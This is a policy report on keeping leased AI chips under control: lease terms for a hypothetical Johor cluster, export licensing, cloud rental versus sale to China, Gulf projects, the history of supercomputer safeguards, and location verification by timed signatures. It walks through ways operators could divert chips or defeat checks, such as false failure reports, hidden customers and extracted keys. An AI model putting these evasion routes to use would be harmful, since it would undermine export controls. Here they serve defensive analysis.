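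A return clause that lets the lessor name any place doesn't prevent local release, since the lessor might name a dealer's warehouse in Johor to get a quick sale. A lease meant to control where the hardware goes should name a depot in advance and rule out local release.

Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so delivering the 1,250 servers would mean moving more than 160 tonnes, not counting packaging. The lease should specify crates that meet the manufacturer's requirements, numbered seals, and a packing list that gives the serial number of every chip in each crate, so that if a seal arrives broken, the provider knows which chips to check first.

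Velo3D owes its ordinary rent until it returns the equipment. The equivalent rent for Johor would be about $6 million a month. If H100 time still sold for much more than the rent, the operator could profit by returning the chips late. A higher rent after the end date would reduce this incentive, and a duty to switch the chips off would bar the operator from using them.

Velo3D must return the equipment in the same working order as when Velo3D installed it, apart from reasonable wear. It must also pay for any repairs the manufacturer requires before accepting the equipment under a maintenance contract. For chips, the parties might agree on a 24-hour test at a stated speed, with a limit on memory errors. The provider could read each chip's electronic serial number during the same test to help count the chips.

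Velo3D must have the manufacturer or another approved firm remove its proprietary data from the equipment's storage, and the 2015 lease also requires documents proving the removal. This protects the lessee and its customers, but erasing a server's drives may destroy the records of how it was used. The Johor operator should therefore copy the job and customer records before it wipes the drives, and the copies should be kept for an agreed period. An independent custodian could hold them so that the provider sees customers' secrets only with good reason.

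The provider then has to reconcile the serial numbers. Suppose the operator received 10,000 chips and installed 300 replacements during the lease. The provider should be able to account for 10,300 serial numbers. If 10,000 working chips come back and the manufacturer has receipts for 290 failed ones, ten are missing, even though a count of working chips would show a full return.

### Licences for a return or a new lease

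A return can require a license even though the provider has owned the chips all along. US rules do not treat sending them from Johor to the United States as a re-export, but the parties would still have to check Malaysian law. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that exporters of high-performance American AI chips need a permit and must give 30 days' notice.

A depot in Singapore would be more convenient, but a shipment there from Johor is a re-export. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists Singapore with Malaysia among the five countries under the November 2026 licence requirement. An American provider receiving its own chips might qualify for the exemption for companies with US headquarters, which requires monthly reports.

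The requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia, so a new lease to a Malaysian company could need a licence because of where that company is headquartered, even if the servers stayed in the same hall.

The party that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips is generally the one that needs the licence. If the chips are later put to a restricted use, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places the licensing duty on the data centre's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer". Morrison Foerster add that this control applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export. Pinsent Masons recommend that the lease also cover end-user certificates, which are signed statements of who will use the goods and for what.

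In Johor, it would be sensible for the provider to apply for any licence needed for the return or a new lease, since it chooses the depot and the next lessee. The operator would apply for any licence needed because of its own customers. This division would not excuse either party for making a transfer it knew was unlicensed.

The lease also needs to specify what happens if a government refuses permission to ship the chips or takes months to decide. Otherwise the operator has to return chips that it cannot lawfully ship. The lease could let them stay in the hall, switched off and under seal, until the licence arrives or the provider finds a permitted destination.

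### A term sheet for Johor

The draft below is for the invented lease, and a Malaysian lawyer would need to review it. The last column gives the closest model for each term. Terms marked "new" are proposals.

| Subject | Term | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The chips stay in the named hall and rack positions. Any move needs the provider's written consent first. | Velo3D, with less detail |
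| Transfer | The operator may sell computing time, but may not sell, pledge or sublet the machines without consent. | Velo3D, adapted for a cloud company |
| Customers | Before service starts, the operator names any customer that will use more than 500 chips, and its ultimate parent company. | New |
| Subtenants | An approved subtenant accepts the same duties in an agreement with the provider. | Micromart, without the direct agreement |
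| Serial numbers | The operator confirms the serial number and position of every chip on delivery and each month. | CoreWeave, mainly for racks |
| Inspection | Four times a year, on two days' notice, an inspector checks 150 servers of the inspector's choice and the customer accounts. The landlord agrees before delivery. | Velo3D and CoreWeave, on looser terms |
| Failed chips | The operator reports a failure within five days and sends the part to the manufacturer or provider within 30. A part it cannot produce counts as missing, and it pays the set sum. | Velo3D for payment; the rest is new |
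| Return | The operator packs, insures and ships every chip to the provider's US depot within 30 days, at its own cost. Neither party releases chips locally. | Velo3D and CapEdge; the ban on local release is new |
| Condition and data | Each chip passes an agreed test. The operator deposits its usage records with a custodian, then erases the drives. | Velo3D; the deposit of records is new |
| Licences | The provider applies for returns and new leases, and the operator for its own customers. Chips awaiting permission stay off and sealed. | New |
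| Late return | The operator switches the chips off and pays double rent, unless a licence is the cause of the delay. | Velo3D, at ordinary rent |

### Three events

Suppose the operator moves 2,000 chips to a second building with cheaper electricity, without asking. This breaks the site clause, even if the same staff run the same jobs there. The next monthly list will either show the move or be false. If it is false, an inspector who checks 150 servers will almost certainly find some missing.

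At the rate assumed for the whole Johor cluster, 2,000 chips would need about 145 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Quarterly inspections would therefore reveal that the chips were missing before a training run of that size could finish. This holds for any group smaller than about 3,200 chips, if its run began after the move and used no other chips. But the provider might reasonably hesitate to end a $300 million lease over an unauthorised move to a decent building. It could instead demand that the chips be returned to the first site, or approve the second site after inspecting it.

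In the second case, the operator reserves 4,000 chips for an undisclosed customer for six months. The chips stay in their racks, so every serial number matches and site inspectors find nothing wrong. The provider does not know the customer exists, so the customer has signed no undertaking. The customer could reach the 10^25 threshold in about 72 days.

The provider's best chance of finding a hidden customer is to check the customer accounts. Six months' use of 4,000 chips should produce large payments, which an auditor could compare with the register of customers. If the payments go to an affiliate outside the lease, the chips may look idle to the auditor, or the operator may appear to be using them itself. The lease should therefore let the auditor examine affiliates' receipts from the chips, though the operator would probably resist that. If the hidden customer's parent company is in China,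 the operator may also need a US licence, depending on how much capacity it provides.

In the third case, the operator reports that 200 chips, 2% of the fleet, have failed beyond repair. That need not look suspicious for hardware that runs day and night. On Velo3D's payment scale, the operator would owe the provider $4.8 million for them after two years. If a buyer who could not obtain chips legally offered $35,000 each, the operator could sell them, falsely report them as failed, pay the provider and keep $2.2 million. The provider, paid in full, would have no financial reason to investigate.

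The draft lease makes a false report harder by requiring the operator to return the 200 chips themselves. The operator might send dead chips from another source with altered markings, since a dead chip's electronic serial number can't be read. The manufacturer might still recognise the substitution from its production records. Two hundred chips would take about four years to reach the EU threshold, so a single false report matters little for large-scale training. If fifty operators made the same false report, they would release another 10,000 chips, and each lessor would see only its own 200.

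## Keeping chips in facilities the provider controls

The Johor provider needs serial-number lists, inspections and returned parts because the operator has the chips. If the provider keeps the chips in a building it runs and sells only their use, the operator has nothing to move, pledge or report as broken. This arrangement gives a supplier firmer control over where its hardware is than any lease clause does, and cloud companies already use it for ordinary commercial reasons.

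### Keys, staff and servers

Under remote rental, the customer logs in over a network, sends its data and programs, and receives the results. Suppose the provider puts the 10,000 chips in its own data centre in Texas and the Johor company becomes a customer. The provider's staff control access to the building, replace failed parts and decide what leaves. One of them could steal a server, but the provider would bear the loss, so it has a strong incentive to keep track of its hardware.

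A customer may want the chips closer to home, perhaps because its government wants certain data to stay in the country. The provider could then run a data hall in Johor, for example. Its employees or contractors would have the keys to the racks, while a landlord might control the outer doors and the power supply. Malaysian authorities could order these workers to provide access. The provider could pull a server from its rack at any time, but exporting it would require a permit and 30 days' notice, which would give a government that wanted to keep the chips time to act.

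In a monitored facility, the customer can own the chips and employ the technicians while a monitor, such as the chipmaker, a government or an inspection agency, watches through cameras, seals, logs and visits. The monitor might hold a second key, so that nobody can open a cage alone. If it doesn't, the customer can remove a server and the monitor will find out only afterwards. Because the monitor doesn't own the server, what it can do then depends on the contract or on export law.

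| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Who staffs the site | Who can remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote rental from the provider's own site | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Provider-run site in the customer's country | Provider, often with a local landlord | Provider's employees or contractors, under local law | Provider, though the host government could seize it or stop it leaving |
| Customer-owned cluster in a monitored facility | Customer, perhaps with a second lock for the monitor | Customer, with inspectors resident or visiting | Customer, though the monitor may detect or refuse the removal |

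Keeping the chips in the provider's own facility addresses two of the three breaches imagined for the Johor lease. The customer can't move 2,000 chips out of the provider's hall, and the provider's own technicians decide which chips have failed. It does much less about the third breach, in which an undisclosed company uses 4,000 chips for six months, because the Johor customer could resell its access without anyone touching a server. The provider would learn more than a lessor, since its billing records would show 4,000 chips running around the clock, but those records would name only the Johor customer.

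A provider that keeps possession of the chips also has to pay for the building, electricity and technicians. A finance vehicle would have to hire a company to run the site, and that company would control physical access to the chips.

### The case for renting to China

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, a less powerful chip designed for that market under American export limits. CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a commentary first published that week by RAND, argued that the United States should instead keep the chips with American cloud companies and rent Chinese customers time on them.

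According to the commentary, a sale gives up control for good, because the chips disappear into data centres with unknown users. A cloud company can shut off access at any stage if relations worsen or a threat appears. It can also check who its customers are and look for connections to the Chinese military. A customer with only a login would find it harder to pass the computing on to someone else than one who has the chips. Owners replace their chips every three or four years, whereas renters have to renew their access, and each renewal is a chance to negotiate. American companies would earn money both from selling the chips to the cloud company and from renting them out.

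The strongest argument for keeping chips in facilities the provider controls is that the provider can end access. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, note that cloud providers already meter use for billing and could in principle adjust or revoke access in real time. An owner of chips in a Chinese data centre could not end access just by closing an account.

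Customer checks are less reliable. Tang and Tran cite reports that actors linked to China have used intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions to hide their identities from cloud providers. A customer can also split its work across many rentals, each too small to attract attention. Some experts in the institute's working group thought that if a user could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower. Providers would then be checking many researchers and start-ups who had done nothing unusual.

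The argument about renewals depends on contract length. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that much of the computing capacity under construction in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Such a renter would negotiate with its supplier less often than an owner who replaces chips every three or four years. American cloud companies could insist on shorter contracts, but lenders prefer long ones because they secure the income that repays the debt. Even monthly renewals might come too late for a regulator, since the Johor fleet could reach the EU's threshold within a month.

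### Models trained on rented chips

A rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. This was all legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, but BIS has since restricted some remote access.

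Tan also gives the opposing view of the INF Tech case, that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models, but even if each chip were only as fast as an H100 and ran at the rate assumed for Johor, the 2,300 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 126 days. Tencent's 15,000 would take 19 days.

A supporter of renting could reply that these companies rented in third countries, and that an American cloud company with chips in the United States would have checked its customers more carefully. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to gather intelligence within its own borders. The customers the government most wants to watch would therefore have the most reason to avoid the arrangement the commentary proposes. Renting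 from American sites would give the government leverage over these customers only if similar chips were hard to rent elsewhere.

### After access ends

A customer that has finished training a model on a provider's chips can download it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest openly available models at around one terabyte. Downloading that much takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. If the provider cut off access to its chips the next day, the customer would still have the model.

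The provider can't solve this by demanding that the customer delete the model. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves more along the way. Even a customer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The provider also controls the site's network connection, so it could limit outgoing data. At 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte would take 100 days to leave. The customer could still use the model at the provider's site, where the provider could switch it off. But many customers are paying in large part to take the model away, and they would question why they should accept a limit that another cloud company doesn't impose. A determined developer might also find a way around the limit.

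Another reply is that a model without chips isn't worth much to a company with many users, so losing access to the chips would hurt it badly. Losing access would do less to stop a group that wanted the model for one harmful purpose. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on only a few. Controlling access is therefore more useful before or during a training run than after it.

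### Customers who go elsewhere

Conditions on rented chips can drive customers to other suppliers. Tan warns that cloud companies would have to do most of the vetting of users, and that the added cost might lead foreign-owned data centres to prefer Chinese chips. Tang and Tran add that owning hardware can be cheaper and more predictable than renting it, and leaves the user less exposed to changes in policy.

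Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues for selling, on the grounds that China will build better chips of its own if it is cut off from American ones, whereas continued sales would help preserve American leadership. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) disputes that sales would create lasting dependence. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, agrees, and notes that Huawei is investing in ways to run CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, on other companies' chips. It suggests that Washington would get more lasting leverage from renting out computing power and exporting American models.

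Later events have weakened the argument for selling. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), American regulators had approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies by June 2026, but the Chinese authorities had not allowed domestic AI companies to buy them. Tang and Tran cite earlier reports that Beijing sometimes approved imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. Beijing was evidently reducing its dependence on American chips even when it could buy them, so it is hard to blame renting for that. But a government that can stop its companies from buying American chips can probably also stop them from renting the chips, which weakens the leverage that renting is supposed to provide.

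The objection is stronger in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, which have no comparable chip industry to protect and will buy from whoever offers the better deal. Tan reports that Chinese suppliers currently have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. American conditions may therefore drive away little business now, but more once the shortage eases.

Tan also argues that Washington can use cloud controls against China only once, because a general cut-off now would give up the threat of one later and encourage China to become self-sufficient. That argument applies to cutting off a whole country. A provider that suspends one customer for lying about its identity can still suspend others, and honest customers have less reason to leave.

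### Who runs the Gulf data centres

The agreements that American companies made in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2024 and 2025 show how much the operator can vary between projects that politicians describe in similar terms. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four of them. G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and the Saudi state's investment fund owns HUMAIN. The position in October 2025 was as follows:

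| Project | Who has the building | Who runs the computing | Security terms beyond export licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | A binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms, as planned | A broad partnership between the two governments, with details unsettled |
| Amazon–HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon, with HUMAIN building its own models | None disclosed |
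| Nvidia–HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | None disclosed |

The Microsoft project resembles a provider-run site in the customer's country, except that the building is the customer's. Microsoft runs its Azure cloud service inside G42's data centres, and in September 2024 the US government approved chips for a facility that Microsoft operates. The companies have not published their agreement. According to Chavez, it provides for quarterly meetings of a joint compliance committee, financial penalties, and arbitration in London, so that Microsoft need not rely on Emirati courts. Microsoft has also considered a "vault-within-a-vault", a separate enclosure that would physically and electronically isolate the advanced chips and model weights.

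These protections seem to stop at the edge of what Microsoft operates. G42 could run other projects in other halls without them.

Under the Nvidia deal, HUMAIN is to own and operate the whole system, starting with 18,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia would only be the seller, with no staff on the site and no control over access to it. Chavez expects American licences for Gulf projects to require usage logs and give the US government inspection rights. Those terms would make the Saudi site a customer-owned cluster in a monitored facility. Otherwise, the deal would be an ordinary sale under licence.

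Who operates the chips matters most in the UAE because of the quantities involved. Under a preliminary agreement, the country could reportedly import up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies with data centres there. American companies would then operate most of the chips, but on Emirati territory. Chavez warns that without clear legal terms, the host country's sovereignty over the physical assets may override American influence, whatever the parties intended.

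Chavez also describes a slower loss of control, which he calls drift. An operator with a licence for 100,000 chips adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each change looks minor and complies with the rules, so nobody reviews the site as a whole. Ten additions of 3,000 chips would amount to three times the Johor fleet. A provider that runs the site would have to install the extra chips itself and could hardly overlook them, but one that only sold the first batch might never hear of the rest.

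Gulf investors also help finance American AI companies. A company that depends on a host country's money may hesitate to enforce terms against that country, even if its own staff control the facility.

### Supercomputers under guard

The United States has monitored powerful computers abroad. From the 1980s, it allowed some foreign institutions to buy American supercomputers only if they accepted limits on who used them and for what. The buyers owned the machines and kept them on their own premises, so this is a precedent for customer-owned clusters.

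India's weather service bought a machine from the American company Cray on such terms in the late 1980s. According to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on a website about the company's history, Cray officials later cited Indian press complaints as evidence that the safeguards worked. The complaints blamed "American highhandedness" for keeping India's aeronautical engineers off the weather service's computer. Cray was defending a sale at the time, but its critics in the Indian press had no reason to exaggerate how well American controls worked.

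*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1996) set out US policy for the following decade. The bureau, which later became BIS, sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in the third tier, which included China, India and Pakistan, needed an individual licence for any computer above 7,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), or above 2,000 Mtops for military users. The government could add safeguards to a licence, and the bureau's paperwork estimates include five minutes for each usage log and half an hour for each monthly report. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) then issued a rule under a new law that required checks on powerful computers after they reached third-tier countries.

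BIS described the safeguards most fully in the following decade. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the standard set for third-tier buyers included these conditions:

- The customer could not re-export the computer, transfer it within the country or make it more powerful without BIS's permission.
- It had to keep the machine in a secure building and monitor its security around the clock.
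- Its security staff had to check programs against the licence, remove any that broke the terms, and keep usage logs for at least two years.
- Nobody could run programs on it remotely unless BIS had authorised it.
- US officials could inspect the site at short notice, examine the software and check whether each user was acceptable.

Several of these terms go further than the draft Johor lease, particularly the right to examine programs. But the customer did most of the monitoring. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* is a letter for the customer to print on its letterhead, promising that its own staff will police the machine. BIS asked most commercial users only for a signed certification.

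For some machines, the government wanted an American to do the checking. Christidis, an IBM engineer who worked on computers for China's weather service, told the trade publication The Next Platform that the export licence required a US citizen to read the logs, which recorded every program that ran. He called himself "a supercomputer policeman" and wrote quarterly reports on whether the machine was doing only weather forecasting.

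That was manageable because the machine had one owner and one purpose. A weather service runs much the same programs every day, so a nuclear-weapons simulation would stand out. A cloud operator's customers run programs that change from week to week and that the operator may never have seen. Someone in Christidis's position in Johor could notice that a job had occupied 4,000 chips for a month, but might not be able to tell what it was for.

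The safeguards covered fewer machines as ordinary computers improved. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 Mtops. Two years later the bureau dropped the term. It expected computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to be widely available within two years, and noted that better networks and software were making it easier to run hard problems on many machines at once. A later update raised the general control level to 190,000 Mtops.

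*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the 1996 decision rested on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that such computers were uncontrollable. After the change, the number of licences fell from 395 a year. GAO also suggested considering physical modifications that would stop buyers from upgrading exported computers past the permitted speed, but the agencies never examined the idea. Exporters of high-performance computers still had to meet the safeguard-plan requirement in August 2026, according to a reprint of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

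### Concentrating chips in monitored sites

Some AI safety researchers want governments to control where nearly all AI chips are kept, as export officials once did with a few supercomputers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival.

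Their draft would prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. That is two ordinary eight-chip servers, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Companies could continue to run existing models. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

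The training limits are strict by current standards. The upper one is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. At the rate assumed earlier, the Johor cluster would pass the lower limit in about 42 minutes and the upper one in under three days.

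Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and nearly five years to reach the upper one, so one unmonitored cluster isn't much use for a forbidden run. But 18 such clusters, worth about $9 million in total, could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about 100 days if they worked together without losing speed. They would lose some speed, though companies continue to publish better methods for training across separate sites. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, discusses possible responses, such as capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers.

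Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, after two years 16 H100s could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 operations today in about 200 days. At the fast end, after one year they could do it in a month. This is why the draft treaty would also restrict some AI research, which is far more intrusive than controlling where chips are kept.

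A site monitored under such a treaty would differ from one run by a cloud company. American staff and locks may satisfy an American provider, but China would have no reason to trust the staff's account of what the chips were doing. Each government would want its own inspectors inside the other's data centres, including military ones. Scher and colleagues accept that these inspections could expose sensitive information and that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

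Barnett's 2026 paper proposes steps governments could take in the meantime to keep the option open. One is to concentrate clusters "above a certain size", though the paper doesn't specify the size. It also recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to use the cloud, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that governments can find. A university department that wanted to buy three eight-chip servers might have to rent computing time instead, and would then depend on a cloud company for work that poses little danger. It is less clear how the recommendation would apply to the Johor operator. Its 10,000 chips would make it large enough to be monitored under the draft treaty, but it might still count as a small buyer next to companies with a million chips or more.

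## Checking that chips are where they should be

Chips can be removed from the Johor operator's building without the provider noticing for weeks, because the draft lease relies on a monthly list from the operator and four inspections a year. The provider could check faster by sending each chip a message over the network and timing its reply. American lawmakers took up this idea mainly to catch smugglers who move chips to China through Southeast Asia, but it would work equally well for a lessor.

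In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne (2024) compared several ways of locating chips and judged timing the most promising. Satellite positioning, which phones use, works badly for locating chips. Its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

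### Timing a reply

The check needs a landmark server, which is a computer in a known place that the checker trusts. The checker might be the chipmaker, the lessor or a government. The steps are:

1. The landmark picks a long random number, records the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends back the signature.
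3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to the chip it meant to reach.
4. The checker converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The operator can't prepare a reply in advance, because it doesn't know the random number. It also can't use a different chip to reply, as long as the key is secret.

If *d* is the distance from the landmark to the chip, *t* the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and *v* the speed of the signal, then

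d ≤ v·t/2.

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply in 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 km, so the chip is within 200 km. Transformer notes that market vendors in Shenzhen openly sell controlled H100s. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

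Radio links and laser links between satellites are faster than fibre, carrying signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A checker who can't rule out such a link should use this higher speed. The 2-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 300 km, which is a looser bound. The shortest possible reply time from Shenzhen falls to about 17 milliseconds, still too long for a chip there to be mistaken for one in Johor.

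Real replies are slower than these minimum times because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre bound and 150 km to the vacuum bound, so a chip that took 10 milliseconds to sign could be right beside the landmark and still have a fibre bound of more than 1,000 km. The checker can subtract some of the signing time, but no more than the fastest possible signature takes, because subtracting more could make the chip appear nearer than it is.

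The operator controls the network around the chip and can delay a reply for as long as it likes, but it can't make the reply arrive before the signal has had time to travel. Delay can therefore make a chip look farther away, but not nearer. For this reason, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes reply time as one-sided evidence. A fast reply to Singapore shows that the chip is near Singapore, but a slow reply doesn't show that it has left.

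A lease should therefore make the operator responsible for producing fast replies, because the provider could never prove from a slow one that the chip had moved. For export controls, CNAS (2025) similarly recommended that chip designers give owners software to prove that a chip is not in China.

### How precise the check is

A circle of 200 km around Singapore covers most of Johor, but also Singapore itself and the Indonesian island of Batam, just across the strait. If the operator shipped the chips to Batam, they could still reply within 2 milliseconds. The operator would also pass the check if it moved the chips to a second building in Johor or rented them to an undisclosed customer.

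Showing that the chips are not in China takes much less precision. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a valid reply within 12 milliseconds rules out Hainan and anywhere farther away, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The method therefore suits an export-control official better than a lessor who wants to know which hall the chips are in.

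Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method, in which the checker uses past measurements to estimate how likely each location is, given the reply time to each landmark, and picks the most likely one. This can give a smaller area than the circles, but it treats a slow reply as a sign of distance, so an operator can mislead it by delaying replies. Circles are safer against a dishonest operator because added delay only makes them bigger.

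Having more landmarks nearby gives a much tighter bound on a chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a bound of 79 km for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in a region with many landmarks, and 298 km for an older V100 whose nearest honest landmark was farther away.

A landmark on the same campus could in principle do much better, if the chip signed quickly and at a steady speed. But the operator could move the landmark along with the chips, so somebody would have to guard it or check its position against other landmarks.

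A precise check also reveals more about the customer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding a secure device to AI chips, suggests having the device time the landmark's replies instead of the other way around. The device might not have to identify itself, and would report only that it was in a permitted area. A Malaysian bank or ministry might find that easier to accept than letting a foreign company map its computers, though both customer and provider would have to trust the device's measurements.

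### The secret key

Timing shows where the key is, but the checker has to assume that the key is still inside the chip. If somebody extracted it, a small computer near Singapore could sign the replies while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The operator has the chips in its own building for four years, which gives it time and privacy to try. A chipmaker can make extraction hard, but it can't promise that nobody with physical access will manage it.

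Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a chip by measurable quirks in its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but telling chips apart in a fleet of 10,000 near-identical ones is harder. Even at 99.9% accuracy, each round of checks in Johor would produce about ten errors, and the provider would have to investigate any mismatches to find out whether chips had really been substituted. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* combines fingerprints with timing for rented chips whose built-in key the renter cannot use. This approach offers weaker guarantees than a cryptographic identity and is meant mainly for hosts that cooperate.

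The other approach is to protect the key better. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a secure processor, designed so that trying to extract the key might destroy the chip. They estimate one to two years for development and another year to produce the enclosures and fit them to existing chips. If work began when the Johor operator signed its four-year lease, at least half the lease would have passed by the time the enclosures were fitted.

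Existing keys can be useful even if some attacks succeed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), another IAPS paper, proposes checks that rely on features chips already have, and IAPS argues that these are worth having if they make evasion more expensive. In the earlier example of falsely reported failures, the operator gained $11,000 on each chip it sold illegally. If faking a chip's location cost more than that, the operator would have no financial reason to do it, although a government that badly wanted the chips might pay anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* points out that anyone diverting a whole data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. But the cost per chip might fall with practice, and nobody has published a reliable figure for it.

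### Chips that do not reply

A chip can reply only if it has power, a network connection and the right software running, so chips in crates, in warehouses or kept as spares cannot reply. This is a serious gap because smuggling usually happens in transit, according to the investigations that Transformer describes. A shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and re-exports them, perhaps without ever switching them on. The provider could partly close the gap by requiring a first valid reply from every chip within, say, 30 days of delivery.

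Some data centres have no outside network connection, usually for security. Their chips can't respond to a distant landmark server, so somebody has to visit to check that they are there.

Even at an ordinary site, a chip may stop responding because it has failed, because the operator is repairing the network, or because it is in another country. If 1% of the Johor fleet is out of service on a normal day, 100 chips won't respond, and the provider can't tell from this alone whether someone has stolen 20 of them.

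The provider can't tell from missing replies whether a chip is broken or stolen, but it can tell how long the chip has gone without replying. Most repairs take days or weeks, so a chip that hasn't replied for two months deserves attention. The draft lease's deadlines for reporting and returning failed chips could run from the last valid reply. The provider would still need the chip itself to confirm that it had failed.

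A list of chips that don't respond to location checks can help investigators with more than a single lease. If many of the chips passed through the same distributor, that distributor is a good place to start. CNAS expects the checks to help identify smuggled devices and the companies that handled them, and to give a better idea of how much smuggling there is.

### Inspections, seals and sworn statements

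Older methods cover some of what timing misses. For a lessor they compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Cost | What it covers | How soon the provider learns of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Landmarks and software, then very little per chip | Every chip that is on and connected | Within a day, if the provider checks daily |
| Inspection | Staff and travel for every site | Usually a sample, including chips that are off | At the next visit, up to three months later under the draft lease |
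| Video walkthrough | Lower than a visit | What the operator's camera shows | At the next call |
| Seals | Low, plus a visit to examine them | Closed racks, cages or crates | When somebody examines the seal |
| Sworn statement | Almost nothing | Whatever the operator lists | At the next statement, if it is true |

In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of location verification. They found that timed replies and physical inspections were the two best methods. Timed replies did better in their cost-benefit comparison, but they concluded that the most effective system would probably combine timed replies with a small number of inspections.

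The landmarks would not cost much. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that they would require 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread across 100,000 chips with an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that is $25 to $125 per chip each year. Across a million chips, it is at most $12.50. Rented cloud servers could do some of the work and reduce the cost further. IAPS researchers also thought that rolling out the necessary firmware, the basic software built into a device, might cost less than $1 million.

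The cost of inspections depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. Suppose a visit costs $20,000. Four visits a year to Johor would cost $80,000, or $8 a chip, about the same as the landmarks. Four visits a year to a site with 16 chips would cost $5,000 a chip. Inspections could therefore work for a lessor with one large customer, but they would be too expensive for a government trying to track chips to hundreds of small buyers.

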